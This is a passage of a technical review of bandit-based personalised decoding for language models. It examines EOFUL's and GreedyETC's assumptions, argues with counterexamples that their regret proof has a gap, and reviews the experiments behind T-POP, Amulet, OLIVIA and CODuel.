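These are worst-case bounds, and an algorithm can learn much sooner than its bound guarantees. But the margins in EOFUL's formula are so wide that learning could still be slow. For d = 4,096, L = 30, T = 10,000, δ = 1/T, σ = 0.1 and λ = 1, √β is about 27. The margin for a direction with no ratings is then also about 27, even though utility is at most 1. It takes about 700 ratings in that direction to bring the margin down to 1. If responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, 10,000 rounds would provide only two or three ratings for each. EOFUL can learn quickly only if the responses differ in far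 fewer directions than the embedding allows.

### EOFUL with a synthetic user

Shin and colleagues tested EOFUL with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model. They averaged the hidden states of its last layer over all tokens to obtain an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The simulated user was a software engineer in New York with questions about hobbies and work. They generated 1,000 queries by randomly combining twenty templates with twenty interests, so at most 400 were different.

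The ratings came from a formula instead of a person. Every entry of the true preference vector was 0.5, so the unknown part of utility was half the sum of the embedding's entries, which has no known connection to how helpful an answer is. The mixing weight γ was 0.8. Linear realizability held by construction, but the true vector has length 32, while the regret bound assumes a length of at most 1. The experiment tests whether EOFUL can learn a hidden linear score, but it can't show whether people would like the results.

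Shin and colleagues compared EOFUL with two baselines on responses of up to 30 tokens. One baseline took the frozen model's most probable token, and the other used the true preference vector with every sign reversed. In the main run, all decoders chose from the model's 15 most probable tokens at each step. Shin and colleagues report that EOFUL's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds and stayed below a tenth of the theoretical bound. Neither baseline learns, and the reversed vector is about as bad a guess as possible, so beating them is a fairly easy test. A comparison with best-of-N, using the same estimate of the preference vector, would have shown whether choosing tokens one by one helped.

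EOFUL converged more slowly in another run of 10,000 rounds that used only the ten most probable tokens. Shin and colleagues say this often happened, depending on the settings and on chance. They suggest that a shorter candidate list limits exploration, while a longer one lets in more bad tokens at the start.

They also print sample replies from the first two and last two rounds. The reference is a decoder that knows the true vector and takes the best-scoring token at each step:

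| Round | Reference decoder | EOFUL | Frozen model, greedy | Reversed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.36 | −26.64 | −9.90 | −34.98 |
| 2 | 3.30 | −17.48 | −17.78 | −41.49 |
| 9,999 | −2.99 | −1.57 | −11.06 | 56.36 |
| 10,000 | 22.87 | 28.34 | 2.68 | −36.90 |

In round 1, EOFUL's reply broke down into repeated, invented phrases about "stress-mangling". Its reply in round 2 was readable but scored about 21 points below the reference. By the end, EOFUL closely imitated the reference decoder. Their replies began with the same eight words in round 9,999 and the same eleven in round 10,000, but soon diverged after the first different word.

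EOFUL scored slightly higher than the reference in both late samples, which is possible because the reference is a greedy decoder and may miss the best response. Regret measured against this reference can therefore be much smaller than the regret in the theorem. In round 9,999, the reversed vector produced a string of garbled character codes that scored 56.36, about 59 points above the reference. The reversed vector's other scores are all between −34 and −42, so the printed figure may lack a minus sign. If the figure is correct, the reference was far from the best response, and the simulated user preferred garbled text.

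### Handling the first rounds

The first reply is garbled because of how EOFUL starts. In round 1, the plausible region contains only the zero vector, so every token scores 0 and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. The weight on the frozen model's probability is also zero, so only the restriction to the most probable tokens keeps the text at all fluent. In the following rounds, large margins continue to favour unusual embeddings, which may belong to unusual text.

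Shin and colleagues advise builders not to show users these early replies. A standard alignment method can answer at first while EOFUL learns from the ratings in the background, and later the system can combine the two. The ellipsoid remains valid because the theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues holds for any rule that chooses responses using only past information. But EOFUL learns only about the kinds of responses that the other method produces. If that method never gives a blunt answer, the margin for bluntness stays large, and EOFUL will tend to try one as soon as it takes over.

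Shin and colleagues also suggest changing the number of candidate tokens over time. The list could start short, to filter out obviously bad tokens, and grow as the estimate improves.

Another solution is to start from a better guess than zero. Yu and colleagues do this for agents that choose between tools. Their method replaces the frozen model's fixed weights for scoring actions with adjustable ones that start at the same values, so the agent initially ranks its options much as the frozen model does, apart from any exploration bonus.

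A similar change is possible in EOFUL. The builder chooses a starting vector θ₀ with some weight on the frozen model's probability and zeros elsewhere. The ridge regression then learns only the difference between θ₀ and the user's vector, using each rating minus the utility that θ₀ predicts. The ellipsoid must be large enough to allow for error in θ₀. A better start would improve the early estimates but wouldn't by itself prevent strange replies, because the ellipsoid's margins would still encourage exploration.

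## Testing the assumptions and the proof behind the guarantees

Shin and colleagues measured how well an open model fits two of their assumptions, DDMC and bounded prefix uncertainty, and the averages were encouraging. But these measurements don't test the conditions that the proofs for EOFUL and GreedyETC require. The proofs also omit a case, and small examples show that the guarantees are either trivial or false, depending on how one reads the small-deviation assumption.

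### Evidence for DDMC

Shin and colleagues used the same averaged hidden states as in their EOFUL experiment. They took questions and answers from HH-RLHF and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They compared pairs of prefixes of equal length and grouped the pairs by how many tokens they shared at the end. For the sequences (a, b, c, d, e, f) and (a, x, y, d, e, f), the four-token prefixes share one final token, the five-token prefixes share two, and the full sequences share three.

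The average distance between embeddings fell as the number of shared tokens rose. It fell most steeply over the first few tokens, and more on HH-RLHF than on TruthfulQA. This held for the Euclidean distance and for the difference between the sums of the two embeddings' entries, which corresponds to a user whose preference vector is all ones. Three other distance measures showed the same trend, as did two more datasets, AdvBench (harmful requests) and Just-Eval (prompts for many kinds of task). Shin and colleagues conclude that DDMC is practical in many scenarios, at least on average or in a relaxed form.

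DDMC, however, must hold for every pair, and an average can fall while some gaps widen. If one gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 and another grows from 0 to 0.3, the average drops from 0.25 to 0.20. The groups also contain different pairs, so the averages don't show what happens to a given pair when both prefixes receive the same token.

Some of the decline may come from including identical prefixes, which always have a distance of 0. In the example above, the one-token prefixes are both "a", and Shin and colleagues list them among the pairs with one shared token. Even if any two different prefixes were exactly 1 apart, the average distance in this example would fall from 1 for pairs with no shared tokens to 0.5 for pairs with one. Two answers to the same question share the whole question, which could add many pairs of identical prefixes, and the paper does not report excluding them.

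Averaging the hidden states also shrinks the distance between sequences. When a token is added to a prefix of n tokens, the earlier hidden states stay the same but count for less in the average. If the new token has the same hidden state in both sequences, the distance between their averages shrinks by a factor of n/(n + 1), whatever the text means. Ten such tokens after two different ten-token openings would halve the distance.

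A smaller distance between embeddings doesn't imply a smaller gap in utility. Suppose the difference between two embeddings is (1, 0) before a shared token and (0, 0.5) after it. The distance has halved, but for a user with preference vector (0, 1), the utility gap has grown from 0 to 0.5. For DDMC to hold for every preference vector, the new difference would have to be the old one multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. None of the measurements test this condition.

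### The 1.25 ratio

To test the assumption of bounded prefix uncertainty, Shin and colleagues divided the norm of each prefix by that of the finished response. The ratio did not exceed 1.25 at any position in their EOFUL experiment. They infer that the assumption multiplies regret by at most 1.25, apart from the factor L.

But they measured the ratio with Σ, as in the printed condition, whereas the proof requires Σ⁻¹. The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier example with 99 ratings in a single direction, the ratio is 0.1 with Σ and 10 with Σ⁻¹.

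The constant c in the regret bound is therefore still unknown. It could be small, since averaging makes a long prefix's embedding resemble that of the full response. But the number of rounds before EOFUL's bound becomes informative grows with c², so doubling c from 1.25 to 2.5 would quadruple that number. The ratio also depends on which responses the system has already rated, and this experiment had one simulated user and at most 400 different queries.

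### Under DDMC, only the score of a prefix matters

The next three arguments are this report's own. They use the assumptions as Shin and colleagues word them in the conference paper.

As the hidden-response problem showed, if two prefixes of the same length have equal utility, DDMC requires their utilities to remain equal when the same token is added to each. For a given query, the utility of y:τ therefore depends only on the token τ, the length of y and the utility of y.

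This is hard to reconcile with language. If a user gives the drafts "The food was" and "The wait was" the same score, adding "long" would have to change both scores by the same amount.

The condition is especially restrictive when utility is the model's own probability, which is the case Shin and colleagues use to explain greedy decoding. Let y and z be equally long and equally probable. DDMC requires

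p(y) · p(τ | y) = p(z) · p(τ | z)

for every token τ, so p(τ | y) = p(τ | z). Equally likely prefixes must have identical next-token distributions. Using log-probability instead leads to the same conclusion, as does any other strictly increasing function of probability.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. If y is 1 percent more probable than z, under DDMC their probabilities for any next token can differ by at most two percentage points. Fifteen candidates at each of five positions give 759,375 prefixes. If none has a probability below e⁻⁵⁰, they fall into about 5,000 bands, each 1 percent wide, with an average of 150 prefixes per band. All the prefixes in a band would need nearly the same next-token probabilities, even if some are about the singer and others about the car park.

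The concert example also violates DDMC. "It" has probability 0.5 and "Great" has 0.4. Adding "fun" to each changes the probabilities to 0 and 0.36, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.36.

### If every wrong token costs little, every response is good

Shin and colleagues state the small-deviation assumption, which sets a limit of ε on the first wrong token, for "a sequence" that departs from the best one. This most naturally means every such sequence. But they justify the assumption by what "any practical algorithm" would do, which suggests that it covers only the sequence the algorithm chooses. The two readings have very different consequences.

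Take the first reading and fix the length at L. Let o be the best response and a any other response. To compare their first k tokens, consider the hybrid

o₁ … oₖ₋₁ aₖ.

The hybrid leaves the best response at position k at the earliest, so its utility is within ε of that of o₁ … oₖ. It also ends in the same token as a₁ … aₖ. By DDMC, the gap between those two is no larger than the gap between o and a one position earlier. Each position therefore adds at most ε, and by induction

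|u(o) − u(a)| ≤ L · ε.

This holds for every response, however the system chose it, so with ε = 1/√T, a system that picks tokens at random has regret of at most L√T. For T = 10,000 and L = 30, every response's utility is within 0.3 of the best, so random choice has regret of at most 3,000. EOFUL's stated bound for the same values, with 4,096 features and c = 1.25, is about 730,000, although regret can't exceed 10,000 when utility lies between 0 and 1.

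The proof of GreedyETC's guarantee requires the small-deviation assumption to apply to finished text. If it does, the same argument gives random choice a bound of order √T, which is tighter than GreedyETC's bound of order T^(2/3).

On this reading, the theorems describe a problem with almost nothing to learn. Shin and colleagues defend the small-deviation assumption by noting that utilities may still differ greatly after the first wrong token. The assumption alone does allow this, as the hidden-response problem shows, but DDMC rules out such differences.

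### If only the chosen departure is small, greedy choice can fail

Now suppose that ε limits only the first departure in the response that the algorithm chooses. Responses have exactly three tokens, each A or B. The one-token prefixes have u(A) = 0.5 and u(B) = 0.4, and the rest of the utilities are:

| First two tokens | Utility | Utility after any third token |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.0 | 0 |
| BA | 0.9 | 0 |
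| AB | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| BB | 0 | 0.9 |

DDMC holds for every pair. A and B are 0.1 apart, and they remain 0.1 apart whether A or B follows. For the two-token prefixes, the gaps before and after a shared third token are:

| Pair | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| AA and BA | 0.1 | 0 |
| AA and AB | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| AA and BB | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| BA and AB | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| BA and BB | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AB and BB | 0.1 | 0.1 |

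Greedy choice selects A twice and ends with a utility of 0. The best responses begin with BB and have a utility of 0.9. Greedy choice diverges from them at the first token, where the difference is 0.1. According to the theorem, the loss should therefore be at most 0.1, but it is 0.9.

A smaller ε doesn't reduce the loss from greedy choice. If u(A) = 0.4 + ε, u(AA) = 0.9 + ε and u(AB) = ε, and AB leads to 0.9 − ε, all the DDMC conditions still hold and greedy choice still loses 0.9.

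The failure doesn't depend on the fixed length either. Suppose a response may end at any point within three tokens, and let u(A) = 0.9, u(B) = 0.8, u(AA) = 0.9, u(BA) = 0.8, u(AB) = 0.2 and u(BB) = 0.1. Ending after these two-token prefixes gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively, and ending earlier gives 0.5. Greedy choice takes A, A and EOS for a utility of 0.1, while B, B and EOS would earn 0.8. (DDMC also covers strings nobody would see. It holds if three-token strings that don't end in EOS are worth 0, and other strings that continue after EOS are worth 0.5, except for EOS followed by B, which is worth 0.4.)

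The theorem's limit of ε is wrong even if every first departure is small. Suppose again that responses have three tokens, with u(A) = 0.5, u(B) = 0.4, u(AA) = 0.6, u(AB) = u(BA) = 0.5 and u(BB) = 0.4, and that any third token changes a utility of s to 1 − s. DDMC holds, and every first departure from the best response changes utility by at most 0.1. But greedy choice gets 0.4, the lowest score of any response, while the best response gets 0.6, a gap of 0.2.

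### The missing case in the proof

Write Rₖ for the level-k regret in EOFUL's proof, which is the best response's lead over the chosen one after k tokens. With a known utility, the proof establishes

Rₖ ≤ |Rₖ₋₁|

and applies this repeatedly to conclude that the final loss is no larger than the first gap.

In the first example, R₁ = −0.1, R₂ = −1 and R₃ = 0.9. Each step satisfies the inequality, since −1 ≤ 0.1 and 0.9 ≤ 1. But applying it repeatedly requires |R₂| ≤ |R₁|, which fails because |R₂| = 1 and |R₁| = 0.1. The inequality limits how far the algorithm can fall behind but not how far it can get ahead. Under DDMC, the next token can then turn a large lead into an equally large deficit.

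Shin and colleagues begin this step by assuming that Rₖ is never negative, and they don't cover the case where it is. They refer back to this argument in their proof of the greedy theorem and repeat it in their outline for lookahead decoding.

On this reading, the proof is flawed and the regret theorem itself is false. The first example becomes a counterexample if each utility u is replaced with (u + 1)/2 and that number is used as a one-dimensional embedding with θ = 1. Linear realizability and DDMC then hold, and the uncertainty of a prefix is never more than twice that of the finished response. Once EOFUL's plausible region contains the true θ, EOFUL ranks candidates by their true utility and chooses AA in every round. It then loses 0.45 per round, or about 4,500 over 10,000 rounds, however small the first departure is.

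GreedyETC has some protection because it scores finished text and can stop at a good point, but its proof has the same gap. Suppose responses have up to three words, each either A or B. An empty response scores 0, "A" scores 0.5 and "B" scores 0.4. Adding A to a one-word text leaves its score unchanged, and adding B lowers it by 0.4. Adding B to a two-word text changes its score from s to 1 − s, and adding A changes it to 0. The finished-text version of DDMC holds for all such texts. Even with exact averages, GreedyETC ends with a score of 0.5, whether it stops after "A" or continues, although "BBB" scores 1.

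### What would repair the result

A stronger, one-sided version of DDMC would close the gap:

u(y:τ) − u(z:τ) ≤ max(0, u(y) − u(z))

for all equally long y and z and every token τ. This means that the better of two prefixes stays at least as good after any shared token, and its lead never grows. A lead can then no longer become a deficit. EOFUL's loss in a round is at most the sum of its estimation errors, so the proof no longer needs the small-deviation assumption. With a known utility, greedy choice finds the best response exactly.

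The condition holds if each token adds a fixed amount to utility regardless of what comes before it, or if utility is the average of fixed token scores. Neither case describes ordinary text well, since "fun" raises a review's utility after "great" and lowers it after "no".

Another repair is to redefine the prefix score as the highest final utility still reachable from that prefix. Greedy choice is then optimal without DDMC. If each score is off by at most δ, greedy choice loses at most 2δ per token, or at most 0.6 over 30 tokens when δ = 0.01. However, the system would have to learn these scores from ratings of finished responses, and they may not be linear even if the utility is.

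No correction or reply has appeared in the obvious places. The proceedings page for Shin and colleagues' paper lists no erratum, and the abstract still presents the result as a justification of greedy decoding. Their summary for general readers repeats this explanation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), the doctoral dissertation of one co-author, lists no chapter on the tokenized bandit. Later work also accepts the result. Qu and colleagues cite the regret guarantee in support of T-POP, provided that DDMC holds, and *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* repeats the point about greedy decoding without mentioning the gap.

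### Does DDMC explain why greedy decoding works?

When utility is the model's probability, the greedy theorem would mean that greedy decoding finds the most probable response or one close to it. Shin and colleagues offer this as a reason for greedy decoding's "unreasonable effectiveness". Only a narrower claim holds, that greedy decoding finds the most probable response if the more probable of two prefixes always remains more probable when the same token is added to both. The concert example violates that condition.

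Greedy decoding has no general guarantee of finding the most probable text, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes, but developers still use it widely, including in Google's Gemini report. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a study of how much text models have memorised, found that other decoding methods could produce more probable continuations of the same length. In those cases, the greedy continuation was usually close to the memorised passage but not identical.

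There is some evidence on the other side. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models assign a higher probability to a better answer than the one greedy decoding gives. On a small puzzle, GPT-4o-mini's greedy answer was correct, and its log-probability was 19.8 higher than that of the reference answer. But the test covered only one constrained puzzle and one alternative answer, and the paper recommends a narrow interpretation.

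Even finding the most probable response would not explain good output, as Stahlberg and Byrne's empty translations showed. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) applied their search method to several other models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and two instruction-tuned versions of it. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the most probable outputs of LLaMA models are still often empty, although the non-empty ones from the instruction-tuned models are usually good. Aboulalaâ points out that choosing the most probable response is the right rule only if every incorrect response is equally bad, so that a nearly correct response is no better than nonsense.

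Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, offer an explanation that doesn't need DDMC. (Yang also co-wrote the tokenized bandit paper.) They measure a model's branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, by exponentiating the average entropy per token. In Llama models, alignment training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. It also usually fell as the response got longer.

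A branching factor of 12 means the next token is as uncertain as the roll of a fair twelve-sided die. With a branching factor of 1.2 and only two candidate tokens, the more probable one has a probability of about 95.5 percent. Greedy decoding and sampling then pick the same token most of the time, so the choice of decoding method matters little.

This explains the small differences between decoding methods in aligned models, but it doesn't show that the greedy response is the best one. It is also less relevant to a steered decoder, which is meant to depart from the model's most probable tokens when the user wants something else. Shin and colleagues note that sampling often does better than greedy decoding, for example in open-ended creative writing, and suggest that the better method depends on the task.

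### A practical test

A builder who wants to choose tokens by prefix score can check whether that works for their own prompts and scorer:

1. **Choose the right scores.** Use the scorer that the decoder will use in practice, preferably one trained on prefixes, as Rashid et al. propose. For GreedyETC, ask people to rate short finished drafts instead.
2. **Collect pairs of prefixes.** For at least 100 real prompts, sample different prefixes of the same length, at several lengths. Leave out identical prefixes, and include pairs with nearly equal scores, since these are the hardest cases for DDMC.
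3. **Add the same text to both.** Use likely continuations of each prefix in turn, and try both single tokens and whole phrases. Record the two scores before and after.
4. **Count widened gaps and reversals separately.** A widened gap violates DDMC. A reversal, where the better prefix becomes the worse one, violates the one-sided condition that would repair the proof. If the scores come from people, repeat some ratings to see how much they vary by chance.
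5. **Search a small tree completely.** At each of six steps, let the frozen model propose four blocks of five tokens. This gives 4,096 responses of 30 tokens per prompt. Score them all as finished responses, and compare the one that greedy choice finds with the best and with the average.

The complete search is the most informative step because it measures the loss directly. For 50 prompts, it requires about 205,000 scorings of finished responses and 1.4 million generated tokens. A useful summary is the share of the possible improvement that greedy choice achieves:

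(greedy − average) / (best − average).

If the average response scores 0.50, the greedy one 0.58 and the best one 0.60, the share is 80 percent. In the first counterexample it is −89 percent, so greedy choice does much worse than picking at random. If the best response is hardly better than the average, every method will do about equally well and steering can improve the response very little.

The test on pairs helps to explain a poor result, but finding no reversals is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 300 random pairs show none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, if reversals are independent, about a quarter of 30-token responses would contain at least one.

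For EOFUL, the builder should also record the ratio of each prefix's uncertainty to that of the finished response, both computed with Σ⁻¹. If this ratio keeps rising with the number of ratings, the system is learning about finished responses but not about the prefixes it uses to choose tokens. If greedy choice achieves only a small share of the possible improvement, the builder can instead score several complete drafts with the same estimate, which avoids relying on prefix scores.

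## Learning from users' feedback in working systems

EOFUL and GreedyETC learn from numerical ratings of one response at a time. Many people find it easier to choose between two responses, and some systems can get more informative feedback, such as a written description of the user's taste or a check on every step. Recent systems use all of these kinds of feedback, and their results come more from experiments than from theorems.

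### T-POP: one choice per question

T-POP, which Qu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, steers a frozen model with a small reward network that starts without any data about the user. Each question goes as follows:

1. The system starts two empty responses, a greedy one and an exploratory one.
2. At each position, it takes the 40 most probable next tokens for each response and pools them, which gives up to 80 candidates.
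3. It extends the greedy response with the token that has the highest score, p(a | s) + ω · r(sa), where r is the reward network's output and ω is the reward weight.
4. It extends the exploratory response with the token that has the highest total of the same score and a bonus for uncertainty.
5. The user reads both finished responses and picks one.
6. The system retrains the reward network on all choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry model. This happens in the background, so the next question doesn't have to wait.

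The bonus is

ω · ν · √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g),

where ν sets the amount of exploration and g is the difference between the gradients of r for the two responses. A gradient lists how much the output would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. V records the differences that the system has already explored. If r were linear, the gradient would be the embedding itself, and the bonus would be EOFUL's margin applied to the difference between two responses.

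Suppose both responses so far are "It". The base model gives "rocked" probability 0.40 and "dragged" 0.35, and the reward network outputs 0.20 for "rocked" and 0.10 for "dragged". With ω = 1, the scores are 0.60 and 0.45, so the greedy response continues with "rocked". Adding "rocked" to the exploratory response would make the two identical, so g is zero and "rocked" gets no bonus. If "dragged" gets a bonus of 0.30, its total is 0.75 and the exploratory response continues with "dragged". The user's choice between the two responses then shows whether they value candour.

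A builder should check three details of this design. First, the score uses raw probabilities, so a reward advantage of 0.01 is enough to pick a token with probability 0.0001 over one with probability 0.01. This makes the limit on candidates the main protection against implausible tokens. Second, the printed algorithm updates V after every token, although the user makes only one choice per pair. A 128-token pair can add 128 entries to V, so the bonus may shrink much faster than the evidence justifies. Third, the reward network is trained only on finished responses but has to score prefixes. Xu and colleagues raised the same objection to ARGS.

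### How well T-POP worked

Qu and colleagues tested T-POP on versions of Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The simulated user, GPT-4o, wanted answers that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. Its instructions were to judge only this attribute and ignore general quality. ArmoRM, a separate reward model, then scored the responses. The table gives its scores, averaged over the four preferences and four sets of questions:

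| Model | Unsteered | Preference in the prompt | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.415 | 0.498 |
| Qwen2 | 0.358 | 0.380 | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.345 | 0.365 | 0.533 | 0.535 |

T-POP's average gain over Amulet, a method that amplifies a written preference, was 14.7 percent. Nearly all of it came from Mistral and Qwen2. On Llama, the reported averages are 0.535 for T-POP and 0.5325 for Amulet, although Amulet's individual results in the same table average about 0.52.

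Amulet was also given the user's preference in a sentence, such as "Your answer should be concise as much as possible", while T-POP had to infer it from up to 100 choices. This shows that T-POP can recover a preference from choices, but a user who can write such a sentence doesn't need to make that many choices.

With GPT-4o as the judge, T-POP's responses beat the unsteered model's 94.2 percent of the time, while simply putting the preference in the prompt won about 89 percent of the time. The result for prompting depends heavily on the judge. For concise answers from Llama, prompting won more than 96 percent of the time with GPT-4o as the judge but only 73.4 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. In the same test, T-POP and Amulet stayed above 90 percent with all three judges and averaged 95.5 and 95.4 percent, respectively.

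T-POP made most of its improvement within 20 interactions. In the same setting, its ArmoRM score rose from 0.39 without steering to 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end, while Amulet reached 0.67 without any feedback. Scores peaked between 40 and 60 interactions and then levelled off or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues say may be due to overfitting. The best reward weight was about 1, and scores fell at 2 and 5.

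The uncertainty bonus clearly improved T-POP's score. After 20 choices, T-POP scored 0.64 with the bonus. It scored 0.57 with high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and 0.51 when the base model generated the second response at random.

T-POP also seemed to tolerate mistaken choices. When the experiment reversed 30 percent of the user's choices, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. But with 49 of 100 choices reversed, the feedback contained almost no information about the preference, and the score was still 0.610. An untrained reward network scored 0.451, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. With 89 reversed, the network should have learned to avoid concise answers, but the score was 0.493, still above that of the untrained network. Chance may explain these results, or steering may have had a side effect that ArmoRM scores highly. It is unclear how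 much of the gain in this setting came from the user's choices until someone repeats the test with several sets of shuffled choices.

T-POP took 23.3 seconds per question, compared with 11.3 for Amulet. It generates two responses with up to 80 candidates each per position, so it may need 160 reward scores per position, or about 20,000 for a response of 128 tokens. Once learning ends, it generates only the greedy response, which needs about a quarter as many scores.

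### Whether the theory covers T-POP

Qu and colleagues support T-POP with two theorems. One, by Verma and colleagues, concerns neural dueling bandits, in which a learner compares pairs of options and predicts their rewards with a neural network. The theorem gives regret of order d√T, where d measures the network's effective complexity. But its learner searches all available options for the best pair, while T-POP builds responses token by token and may miss the best ones.

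The other theorem, the regret bound for the tokenized bandit, covers token-by-token choice but assumes linear utility and a numerical reward from the user. T-POP instead uses a neural network and the user's choice between two responses. The theorem also requires DDMC, and its proof has the gap described earlier.

Combining the two wouldn't be enough either. T-POP maximises the sum of the base model's probability and the reward, so even a perfectly learned reward wouldn't make it choose the user's favourite response. Its implementation also keeps only the diagonal of V, which ignores correlations between the network's weights. The case for T-POP therefore depends on its experiments.

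### Amulet: amplifying a written preference

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses no feedback. The user describes their preference in a sentence, and the system runs the frozen model twice at every position, once with the sentence in the prompt and once without it. A token that becomes more probable when the sentence is present presumably fits the preference.

Amulet treats each token as a separate online learning problem, in which an algorithm improves a distribution over several iterations. Let p be the distribution without the sentence, π₁ the distribution with it and πᵢ the distribution at iteration i. The utility of token a is

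uᵢ(a) = α · log(πᵢ(a) / p(a)).

Each iteration favours tokens with high total utility, with penalties for moving away from π₁ and from the previous distribution. The solution has a closed form:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ exp( [η · (u₁(a) + … + uₜ(a)) + ληt · log π₁(a) + log πₜ(a)] / (ληt + 1) ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving π₁ and η is the learning rate.

Every term is a combination of log π₁ and log p, so the whole procedure amounts to

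π(a) ∝ p(a) · (π₁(a) / p(a))ᵐ

for some number m. With m = 1, this is ordinary prompting. With the settings in the experiments (α = 2, λ = 2, η = 10), m is about 4.5 with 20 iterations, 5.6 with 60 and 6.1 with 100. Suppose the request "be candid" raises "dragged" from 0.35 to 0.45, lowers "rocked" from 0.40 to 0.30 and leaves "ended" at 0.25. With m = 5.6, "dragged" rises to 0.81. A builder could skip the iterations and choose m directly.

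This also explains why the number of iterations matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distribution converges quickly, but their proof requires η(1 + λ) to be below 1, and it is 30 in the experiments. When α equals λ, m keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of iterations. Most runs did best with 40 to 80 iterations and declined with more, as one would expect if steering eventually becomes too strong.

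Amulet had the highest ArmoRM score in 75 percent of 64 combinations of model, question set and preference. It led in all 16 combinations with Llama 3.1 but in only 56 percent of those with Qwen2. When the preference was for verbose answers, Qwen2's average score was 0.30 with Amulet and 0.31 without steering. Amplifying a model's response to the sentence can't help if the model responds to it in the wrong way.

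Amulet carries nothing over from one token's optimisation to the next, or from one response to another. If the user keeps rejecting its answers, it will make the same choices until someone rewrites the sentence describing the user's preference. It can adapt to a new user without retraining, since that user only has to write a new sentence, although Qu and colleagues describe it as unable to do so. However, it can't learn a preference that the user can't put into words.

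### OLIVIA: learning which tool to use

An agent that chooses software tools has far fewer options than a decoder that chooses words. In OLIVIA, the method of Yu and colleagues, the frozen model writes its reasoning as usual, and a linear bandit then picks the tool. Its input is u, the model's last hidden state just before the choice. For each tool a, it keeps a matrix A and a vector b, and scores the tool by

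θ̂ᵀu + α · √(uᵀ A⁻¹ u), with θ̂ = A⁻¹b.

The system calls the tool with the highest score and receives a reward r. It then adds u·uᵀ to that tool's matrix and r·u to its vector. The score is an optimistic estimate like EOFUL's, but each tool has its own preference vector.

For example, let u = (1, 0) and α = 0.1, and suppose a tool starts with A equal to the identity matrix and b = (0.2, 0). Its estimate is 0.2 and its margin is 0.1, so its score is 0.30. If the tool is right, A's first entry becomes 2 and b's becomes 1.2, so the estimate rises to 0.6 and the score to 0.67. If it is wrong, the estimate falls to 0.1 and the score to 0.17.

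The starting value of b is the average of the model's input embeddings for the words in the tool's name. Many models use different weights to read tokens and to score them, so the initial ranking can be far from the model's own, although Yu and colleagues describe the starting value as aligned with the frozen model. In one of their examples, a user wants a short web link for a company event. When the agent got this request as its third task, it made six calls, all to unrelated film and video tools. When the same request came up again as task 935, the agent found all three correct tools after three more wrong calls.

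The experiments used four sets of tool-use tasks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools that the agent chose. ReAct prompts the model to alternate between reasoning and calling tools. CLIN also learns between tasks by updating written notes.

| Model and tasks | ReAct | CLIN | OLIVIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ToolBench | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
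| Qwen3-4B, TaskBench | 0.174 | 0.211 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-4B, TaskBench-MM | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 0.272 | 0.307 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-7B, ToolBench | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.420 |
| Mistral-7B, TaskBench | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| Mistral-7B, TaskBench-MM | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.207 |
| Mistral-7B, BFCL | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.352 |

OLIVIA beat ReAct in all eight tests and CLIN in seven. However, the feedback was unusually good because each task came with a list of correct tools. The agent earned 1 for each call to a listed tool and 0 for any other call. The list also determined how many calls the agent could make. A deployed agent has no such list, so its builder needs another signal, such as whether a call returned usable data.

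Feedback after each step makes learning easier because it shows which choices were right. If an agent makes six calls and learns only that three were correct, there are 20 possible sets of correct calls, whereas a separate reward for each call identifies the correct set. In a test on synthetic data, OLIVIA made the best choice 98.0 percent of the time with step feedback and 36.2 percent with only a final score. Adding the final score to the step feedback made almost no difference.

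Because OLIVIA learns from immediate rewards, it doesn't credit a call for making later calls possible. For example, an agent that must look up a customer number before it can issue a refund will learn to look it up only if the lookup itself earns a reward.

Storage can be a problem too. Mistral-7B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so each tool's matrix has about 16.8 million entries and takes 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The matrices for a hundred tools would take 6.7 gigabytes.

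### Learning from other users

T-POP learns each user's preferences from scratch. If many users share similar tastes, earlier users' choices can provide a better starting point. Suppose 70 percent of past students preferred proofs, 30 percent preferred numbered steps, and students in both groups pick their preferred style 90 percent of the time. If a new student picks numbered steps once, the probability that they prefer numbered steps rises from 30 to 79 percent. A second such choice raises it to 97 percent.

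*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) develops this idea into a method called CODuel. A tutoring system has six personas, each a prompt that makes the model teach in a particular style. For each question, the system shows answers from two personas and the student picks one. Each student asks 24 questions and doesn't return.

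CODuel assumes that a student's utility is linear in seven features: one for each persona and one for how well the persona suits the question, as rated by another model. After each session, it refits a model of how preferences vary among students. It uses this model to form a starting estimate of the next student's preferences, then updates the estimate after each choice the student makes.

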